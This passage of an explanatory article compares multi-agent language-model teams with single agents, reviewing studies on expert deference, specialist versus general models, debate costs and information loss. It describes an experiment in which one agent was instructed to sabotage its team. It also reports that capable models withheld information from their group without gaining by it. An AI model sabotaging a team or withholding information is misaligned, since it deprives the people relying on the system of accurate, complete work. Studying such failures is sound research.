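AI teams look worse than human teams in these results, but Pappu and colleagues didn't test any people. They compared the AI teams with human teams from earlier studies, mostly from the 1980s and around 2000, which didn't all use the same tasks or rules. The models in these experiments were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small, cheap models from 2024, so larger models might defer to an expert more sensibly.

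When nobody named the expert, the AI teams did roughly as human groups usually do, beating their average member but falling short of their best. They differed from human groups only when the team knew who the expert was. Even then, the experts' leads may not have been comparable. An agent that has read the official reasoning for every item is probably much further ahead of its teammates than the best member of an ordinary human group, so ignoring it hurts the team's result more.

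### Meeting in the middle

The conversations suggest why naming the expert helped so little. In one discussion of the Moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent said there were good arguments on both sides and suggested eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues used another language model to count such behaviour in 30 conversations per task. Two people checked a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 94% of them. In the Moon and election tasks, teams did worse when the non-experts proposed more compromises or the expert gave way, and better when the non-experts deferred to the expert. The correlations ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7 in strength. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. These correlations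 don't show that compromise caused the worse results, because a weak argument from the expert could have produced both.

The same tendency could explain why teams in the experiments fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to four to eight agents, whether or not they knew who the expert was. Suppose an item belongs in 12th place, and the expert puts it there while everyone else puts it 4th. If the team takes the average, a team of two puts the item 8th, four places out. A team of four puts it 6th, and a team of eight puts it 5th, seven places out.

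This result doesn't isolate the effect of team size, though, because every team had exactly one expert, who made up half of the smallest team but only an eighth of the largest. A firm that hired seven people who knew nothing about its business would have the same trouble. The result is a reason not to add agents that bring no new knowledge, but a team that grew by adding experts might not get worse.

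Pappu and colleagues suspect that the compromises come from the training that makes models helpful and agreeable, but they didn't test this by comparing the models with versions without that training.

### A saboteur in the team

A team that waters down good advice should also water down bad advice. To test this, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking for a survival task and told it to make the team do badly. None of the other agents had expert information. These teams did only slightly worse than teams without a saboteur.

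This is an advantage for a system that includes services from unknown sellers, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and they never put an expert and a saboteur in the same team. They also didn't test what happens when the team mistakes the saboteur for the expert. A team that follows instructions to copy the expert would probably be easy to sabotage this way, so it would gain accuracy but lose some of its protection.

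### Stronger models and harder questions

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, including larger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. No model received extra information, so the expert on each question was whichever model did best on it.

In their summary, the researchers say that teams did between 6.3% and 41.1% worse than their best member, even when they knew who the expert was. Their detailed results don't support this. Those losses are for teams that didn't know who the expert was, and they are measured against an ideal team that gets a question right whenever at least one member does, rather than against the best single model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

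| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

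On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the uninformed team answered 28% of questions correctly against an ideal of 47.5%, a relative loss of 41%. It was only one percentage point behind the best single model. Teams that knew who the expert was fell about 4% to 24% short of the ideal, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

The ideal is also too demanding, because it gives the team credit for lucky guesses. If four models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right 68% of the time. Discussion could not turn those guesses into a score of 68%, because random guesses contain no information about which answer is right.

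The teams made better use of their strongest member on Humanity's Last Exam than on the survival tasks. GPT-5 scored 29% alone, and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. A simple majority vote without discussion scored 14%, but the team reached 28% after discussion, so the weaker models must often have switched to a better answer. One likely reason is that these questions leave less room for compromise. When members disagree about where to rank a heater, they can compromise on eighth place, but no such compromise is possible when they disagree about which chemical compound is correct.

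On MATH-500, the uninformed team scored more than ten points below its best member, even though mathematics should suit groups particularly well because a correct solution can be shown to be correct. The team consisted of older and weaker models, two of which solved fewer than 40% of the problems alone. Perhaps these two couldn't follow a correct solution, and so weren't persuaded by it.

A system of services wouldn't need to settle such questions by discussion. If its orchestrator could identify which model was right, it could use only that model's answer, and the expertise would no longer go unused. The main problem would then be identifying the expert. The researchers could do this for each question only because they already had the correct answers, which an orchestrator wouldn't have in ordinary use. It could instead always choose the model with the best overall record. On all five benchmarks,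 that model alone did at least as well as the uninformed team, without four rounds of discussion.

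## One general model against specialist systems

An orchestrator that chooses among models is useful only if different models are good at different things. In 2019 Drexler expected them to be, and he later said he had pictured a specialised system behind each specialised service. If one broadly trained model is best at everything, the orchestrator adds little.

### Paying for general ability once

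The 2023 forum post that updated Drexler's model for foundation models uses invented prices to explain why training a new model for each task is wasteful. If automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating a hundred tasks this way costs $100 trillion. If a company instead spends $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion on adapting it to each task, the total is about $1.1 trillion. Adapting the model is cheap because much of what it learns from one kind of material helps with others, so a model that can follow an argument in a newspaper can mostly follow one in a contract.

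At these prices, automation would arrive in one big jump once the general model existed, the opposite of what Hanson predicted. The post acknowledges that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 became gradually more general, which would spread the jump over several models. It also predicts that only a few firms could afford to train the best models.

Some commenters thought this did little to weaken Drexler's argument. One recalled him saying that he could easily imagine the whole system of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. A different commenter thought the post gave him too much credit for predicting millions of AIs, because copies of GPT-4 have the same memories, much the same values and no rival factions. The post's author replied that a copy's values can depend on its instructions, and that GPT-4 did bounded jobs and didn't work with its copies towards long-term goals. The second point was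 true in 2023, but as the commenter pointed out, it had more to do with how OpenAI sold the model than with the model itself. Developers have since built many agents from such models.

Drexler reviewed his report the same year. He thought its abstract model still applied, because one general model can translate, summarise and write code as separate services. He accepted that language models had considerably weakened, but not refuted, his earlier argument that an all-purpose agent would be too complex to be worth building. He still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer a single powerful agent, and he expected the best general products to combine several models.

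His definition of a service would still hold if general models beat narrow ones at every task, and researchers can test whether they do.

### The contest strategy that o3 didn't need

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can earn partial credit by solving easier subtasks and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

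OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its engineers had given the general model o1 extra training on programming and designed a strategy for the contest. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs it had also written, and grouped those that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula tuned on earlier contests then chose which programs to submit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a score of 213, near the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156.

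OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the contest strategy. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their answers.

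This fits Shah's view that integrated systems overtake structured ones as computation grows. But o3 was also trained with much more computation than o1, so the test didn't compare systems with equal resources. The ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, separate the effects better. The original o1 was rated 1673. Extra programming training raised its rating to 1807, and the contest strategy raised it to 2214. Then o3 reached 2724 without the strategy. Specialising helped a lot while the underlying model stayed the same, but a better general model soon surpassed the specialised one.

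Engineers still design such strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar one to get a gold-medal score at IOI 2025 from gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. So a better general model also gives specialists a better starting point.

### Specialists at the same running cost

Comparing systems that take the same amount of computation to run is fairer to specialists. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, the numbers learned in training, for each token. The number of parameters used, called the active parameters, largely determines how much computation a token takes.

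In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) specialised NVIDIA's small Nano model, which has 3 billion active parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million worked solutions and then rewarded it for programs that passed every test. The table gives the percentage of points earned at IOI 2025 and the percentage of problems solved on two other sets, with one attempt each.

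| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (university contest) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before specialising (3 billion active) | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano after specialising (3 billion active) | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.6, general (3 billion active) | 40.8 | 32.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron Ultra, general (55 billion active) | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

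The specialised Nano clearly beat a general model with the same number of active parameters. It also came close to a general model with about 18 times as many, and beat that model at the IOI. Matching active parameters only roughly matches budgets, since one model may write more tokens than another and the specialised model needed extra training. GLM-5.2 beat them all, so a buyer who wanted the best single attempt would still have chosen a general model.

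The specialist also got much of its skill from a general model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the worked solutions used to train it, and scored 55.3% at IOI 2025, higher than the specialist. In effect, the training transferred part of an expensive model's ability to a cheaper one.

They then specialised the much larger Ultra model, this time on solutions from GLM-5.2, and ran it during IOI 2026 under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 high-end chips. To fit more attempts into the time available, they compressed the model, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the previous year's problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The contest didn't include GLM-5.2 with the same chips and strategy, which might have done better still.

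### Doctors' questions

In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 beat every medical language model tested, even though medicine has a huge technical literature and special training ought to help there. But its accuracy score for picking out disease names in a text was 71.3, while the best published result was 90.0. Among smaller downloadable models, the medical ones did better at reasoning than general ones of the same size, much as in programming.

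Careful prompting could also replace specialist training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that showed a general model relevant examples, had it write out its reasoning, asked it each question several times with the answer options in different orders, and combined the results. With this method, the general model matched or beat medically trained models on standard medical tests.

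Researchers have since compared finished products. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested general models against clinical assistants in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and *Nature Medicine* later published a version of the study. That version compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The general models also led on realistic conversations and on real questions from doctors.

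Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 American doctors compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The 620 main questions came from other doctors, and each grader worked in the relevant specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 24.7 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won.

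Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result, because doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain why OpenEvidence beat the other two, whose answers were about as long as its own.

The studies probably disagree partly because their questions came from different sources. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users, and they say the doctors' questions in the other study came from ChatGPT's users. People may ask each product different kinds of question, which may have given each side an advantage on questions from its own users. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won, by a smaller margin, on questions from HealthBench, a separate test set.

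Both studies have other weaknesses. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only about 1% of the doctors it contacted completed it. The other study used 12 graders from one institution, and a reviewer complained before revisions that its design had fundamental flaws (*Peer Review File*). Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points out that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool helps patients.

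The two studies don't settle which kind of system is better for doctors, but they make it hard to argue that general models have made specialist products pointless, since doctors preferred one specialist product even to the newer general models. Feng and colleagues attribute this preference to engineering for a particular group of users, but add that better instructions might have improved the general models' answers.

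### Proteins and weather

General models learn mostly from what people have written, which is little help where the important data isn't text. The best-known specialist system for this kind of data is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and looks up similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines these clues in a way that favours consistent distances between any three positions, since the distances in a real object must be consistent.

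AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from roughly 170,000 examples that scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades. In a 2020 contest on unpublished shapes, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results. GraphCast, a similar system for weather forecasting, learned from about forty years of weather records. In 2023 it beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

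AlphaFold competed with other protein programs and GraphCast with a simulation of the atmosphere, so neither had to beat a general language model. Both systems are strong evidence that specialised data and built-in structure can produce abilities that nobody gets from text alone, but a unified agent could use AlphaFold as a tool, as a chemist does.

Models within biology have also become more general. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, covers DNA and drug-like molecules as well as proteins, and has less structure built in. It predicted how drug-like molecules attach to proteins more accurately than programs made for that job.

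### Small models for repetitive work

Many tasks don't need the best available answer. NVIDIA researchers argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that an agent mostly uses its model for a few simple, repeated tasks, such as filling in the fields another program needs. A model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They suggest starting with a large model, recording the requests it receives and its answers, and sorting them by type. A developer can then train a small model for each common type, usually on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

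One objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. The researchers reply that special training can close the gap, and that agents split hard problems into parts too simple to need deep understanding. The second argument assumes that the work splits cleanly, which Ngo doubted, so it is convincing for reading invoices but not for writing an essay.

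Another objection to specialist models is that their machines may sit idle, and whether this cancels their advantage is still unsettled. Suppose a general model needs 20 times as much computation per request as a specialist. Thousands of customers share the general model and keep its machines busy 80% of the time, while the specialist has one customer and is busy only 4% of the time. Counting idle time, a request uses 20/0.8 = 25 units of machine capacity on the general model and 1/0.04 = 25 on the specialist, so the specialist saves nothing. Small models therefore make most sense where there is a lot of the same work, or where several specialists can share machines.

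*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest version of Google's medical model, MedGemma, had a computing cost 500 times lower than the most expensive model in the comparison. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5% and the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.2%. The gap was wider on writing patient care plans, where MedGemma scored 81.7% and the leading general models about 96%. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter MedGemma beat two larger general models on medical questions but lost to most of the larger ones.

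These results are hard to interpret because, as *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns, the models differ in generation and scale as well as specialisation. If a medical model loses to a general one, that doesn't show that medical training is useless, and a small specialist model's win doesn't show that a general model of the same age and size would have lost.

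### Choosing a model for each request

A company can also use both kinds of model and choose one for each request. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as safety-critical judgements or problems that depend on a long text.

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per request and a large one costs 20. If every request goes to the small model first, and the 20% it can't handle then go to the large one, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, a quarter of the cost of always using the large model. This depends on the small model identifying the requests it can't handle, just as Garicano's law office depends on the junior recognising hard cases.

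ChatGPT users have met this arrangement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a component called a router sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasoned for longer. The router broke down for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. GPT-5 looked like one general model in ChatGPT, but it was a small system of services whose quality depended on the router.

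### One model, many decision-makers

General models have weakened the case for narrow components more than they have weakened Drexler's definition of a service. The programming results support Ngo's argument that shared abilities save money, at least in training. But once a general model exists, running it for every small job can be wasteful, and developers can use its answers to train cheaper specialists. The 2023 post included a similar prediction, that a chief executive's job might always need a very general model while a compressed one could be enough for translation.

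None of this determines how many decision-makers there will be. Suppose the bicycle-lamp company and its main rival both rent copies of the same model. One company tells its copy to cut prices and win customers, and the other tells its copy to protect profits. The copies have the same training and nearly the same abilities, but they work against each other. Conversely, a single agent could use a small model for translation and AlphaFold for protein questions while making every important decision itself.

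## One agent against several on the same budget

The same foundation model can run as a single agent or as a team of copies, so researchers can compare the two more cleanly than they could compare a person with a company. They can keep the model, tools and instructions the same and change only the number of agents. The computing budget is harder to keep the same. Five agents make at least five times as many model calls as one agent making a single attempt, so if the team does better, the extra computation may be the reason.

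### What a debate costs

In a typical AI debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) calculates how many separate answers the model could give with the same number of tokens as the debate.

Suppose the question and instructions take 500 tokens and an answer takes another 500, so each independent answer uses 1,000. Five agents answering once use 5,000 tokens. In the second round they reread the question and write new answers, which uses another 5,000. Each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds 5 × 4 × 500 = 10,000. The debate therefore uses 20,000 tokens, as many as 20 independent answers, and half of them come from agents reading each other's answers.

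For K agents and T rounds, the number of independent answers that would cost the same is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A third round raises it to 35. These figures assume that agents read only the messages from the previous round, and rereading the whole discussion would cost more.

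The simplest way to use 20 independent answers is to pick the most common one. If a model is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over five answers is right about 68% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Voting involves no communication, so a debate has to beat a vote that uses the same amount of compute to show that the discussion helped.

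Whether debate among agents appears to help depends on what it is compared with. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, averaged over 14 combinations of models and benchmarks. A vote over the answers that the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion made the result worse while using more tokens.

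Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then audited nine published studies. Some results allowed teams to be compared with both a single answer and several independent answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of these results, but 53 of those leads disappeared when teams were compared with several answers. Many of the original leads were also small enough to be due to chance. Across all the comparisons with repeated answers or a matched single agent, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The gap was 1.2 points where the study had matched a particular resource, such as thinking tokens.

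These averages don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits themselves. The audit also uses only two of the six benchmarks from the largest matched experiment, and leaves out the one where teams did best.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft recipes

That experiment comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations, which combined up to nine models with six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. The five were a single agent, agents that worked separately, a team with an orchestrator, a team whose members debated, and a team with both an orchestrator and direct messages between members. A final step joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them.

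The table gives the average percentage score for one agent and for a team with an orchestrator.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 |

Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was almost zero, but there was a gain of 81% in financial analysis and a loss of 50% in planning.

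The execution traces, which record what each agent did, suggest why. The planning task is to make objects in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job, and the team used the rest of its budget on messages about the task.

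In financial analysis, the single agent searched for news of a merger, looked at company filings, and then spent its remaining turns checking sources one at a time without covering enough of them. In the team, one agent covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. Each agent could do most of its research without knowing what the others had found.

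Differences in difficulty don't seem to explain the results. Kim and colleagues rated each benchmark's complexity between 0 and 1, and these two scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. This supports the view of Ngo and Shah, Drexler's critics, that a lot depends on how well tasks split into parts. However, Kim and colleagues judged how well the tasks split after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to rate how well new tasks split and use those ratings to predict which ones suit a team.

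The planning result also depends on the orchestrator's decision to split a job that didn't need splitting. A better orchestrator would have given the whole job to one agent and probably lost much less. Dividing the wrong task is a real risk for a team, but the 28.2% result isn't inevitable.

Kim and colleagues also seem to have matched what the systems were allowed to use more closely than what they used. They gave every arrangement the same maximum number of steps and describe the budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Yet single agents took an average of 7.2 turns, while teams with an orchestrator took 27.7. These teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used roughly three times as many tokens.

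Part of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. Agents that worked without communicating scored 57% higher than a single agent on that task, which accounts for most of the 81% gain. Covering more sources seems to have mattered more than exchanging messages. The loss in planning looks worse given that the teams used more computation than the single agent.

On the web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues also built teams that mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This is slight evidence against Ngo's expectation that the overseer would need the most understanding, but it comes from only one benchmark, and the orchestrator didn't have to plan anything very unfamiliar.

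### A threshold of 45% and a 17-fold error rate

Two other figures from this experiment need more caution. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. They fitted a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236p, where p is how many standard deviations the single agent's score is above average. The effect is zero when p = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, or a score of about 45%.

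The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the crossing point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The evidence for a crossing point is also weaker than it looks, because 260 configurations on six benchmarks aren't 260 independent observations. When the researchers allowed for this, the 0.236 was no longer statistically reliable. They say the capability ceiling still held, but the term that stayed reliable shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

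The benchmarks include exceptions on both sides of the threshold. On office tasks, single agents scored 62.9%, but teams that debated scored 66.4%. On command-line tasks, single agents scored only 34.4%, which should have left plenty of room for improvement, but teams with an orchestrator did worse. Some of the pattern would appear even if coordination had no drawbacks, because a team can't improve much on an agent that is already right 95% of the time.

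The fitted model identified the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, so it has some practical use on tasks like these. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it, and it predicted scores poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) put the same idea in the title of the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The idea is plausible for a fixed set of tasks, but people give better models harder work. A model that solves 90% of last year's tasks may solve only 30% of the ones its owner now cares about. So even if the threshold is real, better models won't necessarily make teams useless.

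The other figure is that agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. The researchers estimated the figure from the tokens in execution traces, and they describe it as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed about 53% of tasks on average, and 17 times that would be over 900%.

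Failed tasks rose by an estimated factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and that range may be too high for most of the teams. On average, separate agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For teams with an orchestrator, the ratio was 1.01. The separate agents had no way to correct one another, because nothing compared their answers or took a vote. In the full statistical model, the 17-fold measure did not reliably predict success on its own.

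An orchestrator does seem to reduce some kinds of mistake. Agents forgot or ignored an established fact in about 16–25% of cases without coordination, but in 8.3% with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as two agents misunderstanding who was doing what, occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator alone and in 12.4% when team members could also message each other directly.

### The argument from lost information

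There is also a theoretical reason to expect a team to do worse. Agents have to put what they know into messages, and messages leave things out (Tran and Kiela, 2026, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*).

Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. The team computes the messages from the context, perhaps with some randomness, so M = g(C). Mutual information, written I(Y; C), measures how much knowing C reduces our uncertainty about Y. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

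I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Processing C can't add information about Y that C didn't already contain, so the best possible error rate for an agent with C is at least as low as for an agent with only the messages M. The first agent can compute M for itself and use whatever method the second uses. It may also find a better method that uses information the messages left out.

For example, suppose each of four suppliers is equally likely to be the cheapest, and a price list shows which one is. If the agent with the list reports only that the cheapest supplier is German, and two of the four are German, a second agent choosing a supplier from that report can't be right more than half the time.

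This proof is correct, but it assumes the best possible use of the information, which language models don't achieve. By the same argument, thinking for longer adds no information about the answer, because a model computes its reasoning from the question. Yet models often answer better when they think for longer, because working something out takes computation even when all the facts are there. A second agent's work could help for the same reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same evidence, notes that this result doesn't determine whether a debate will beat a vote.

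The argument also depends on the information starting in one place. If two subsidiaries each have half of a company's sales figures, one can tell the other something new. In an extreme case, three agents each know one binary digit and must work out whether the sum is odd. They need all three digits, because any two give no information about the answer.

The argument can fail when the context is long, even if one agent has all of it. Let C′ be what the agent effectively takes in from C. The inequality guarantees that M is no more informative than C, but M could still be more informative than C′. Ten agents that each read 30 pages carefully and report the main points might do better than one agent that reads all 300 pages and misses a crucial fact.

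Separate tools are another exception. When an agent runs a web search, its next message can contain something that wasn't in C. A single agent with the same tools could run the search too, so a team has an advantage only if the single agent lacks access to the tools, or lacks the time or space to run every search. The financial analysis looks like such a case.

### What happened with equal thinking budgets

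Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the architect of a certain museum was born. They used four models and limited the thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while a team had to divide it. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and two sets of questions.

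| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Teams did better than single agents at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say that neither could reason usefully with so few. Single agents had their clearest lead at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. By 10,000 tokens, they had lost most of that lead, except against the team that worked in sequence. Each agent in that team passes its work to the next, so the team is the closest equivalent of a single agent's reasoning and the best test of what information is lost when agents pass messages.

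On these questions, splitting the budget among several agents lowers scores when the budget is small and makes little difference when it is large. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, where a debate scored 47.0% at the 5,000-token limit, compared with 41.9% for an ordinary single agent. Instructing the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

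Single agents often used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents used about 250 visible thinking tokens and teams about 500. The single agents did better with fewer tokens, which strengthens the result but also means that the systems didn't use equal amounts. In that set, the single agent got 124 questions right that the team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team tended to consider twice as many people and places, which sometimes helped it find the answer but sometimes distracted it from the question.

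Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context to see when a team of agents would catch up with a single agent. The single agent still did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but agents working in sequence did clearly better at 70%. Blanking tokens out produced a similar reversal, but deleting them did not.

The experiment confirms that a team can do better when a single agent can't use its context well, but it doesn't show that ordinary long documents cause enough difficulty for this to happen. Few real documents have 70% of their words replaced at random. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic is closer to the problem of a long, cluttered context, and the single agent kept its lead throughout that test.

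### When nobody has all the information

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange messages to find the answer. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one fact from each agent. The hardest, such as sorting a long list, may require every agent to know all the others' data.

To measure what coordination costs, they gave a single agent all the data and compared success rates:

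relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate).

If the single agent succeeds 80% of the time and the team 41%, the team's success rate is about 49% lower (1 − 41/80). The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, the downloadable model from the programming contest.

| Agents in the team | Easiest tasks: one agent | Easiest tasks: team | Performance lost | Hardest tasks: one agent | Hardest tasks: team | Performance lost |
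|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 15% | 80.0 | 41.0 | 49% |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 33% | 60.0 | 9.0 | 85% |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 46% | 26.7 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

The single agent also does worse further down the table because the amount of data grows with the team. Given the data for 100 agents, it solves only a fifth of the easiest tasks. The team solves only half as many, even though this kind of overload is supposed to favour a team.

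The comparison shows how much dividing the information hurts performance. It doesn't imply that a single agent should be used whenever information is divided, because the single agent in the comparison received everything at once. If two hospitals can't share their patient records, no agent can receive both sets, and the choice is between a team that communicates badly and agents that don't communicate at all.

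The test also put the teams at a disadvantage in some ways. The score was the share of agents that submitted the right answer, whereas a company usually needs only one correct report. The teams also had no appointed orchestrator, and an ordinary program could have sorted the list without mistakes.

The agents had more trouble combining information than sending it. On the tasks that needed one fact from each agent, teams often chose a collector by themselves and sent it their results. But some agents submitted an answer too early, including one that had heard from only 28 of the 99 others. In other runs the agents never agreed, and one team of 100 submitted 12 different answers. Sometimes an agent had all the data and still got the sum wrong by one. On the hardest tasks, choosing a collector made results worse because it left one agent with too much to read, like Garicano's overloaded senior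 lawyer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found an even larger loss with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Five agents had to choose among four candidates in a hidden-profile task like those in the psychology experiments. After debating, they chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, while a single agent with all the evidence did so 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Debating was better than voting without discussion, which scored 7.7%, but both did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25%. All five agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

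A better model may not solve this by itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports on groups of models that were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models held back information even though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing helped these models, while less capable models that shared readily did better with explicit rules for communicating.

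### How many agents?

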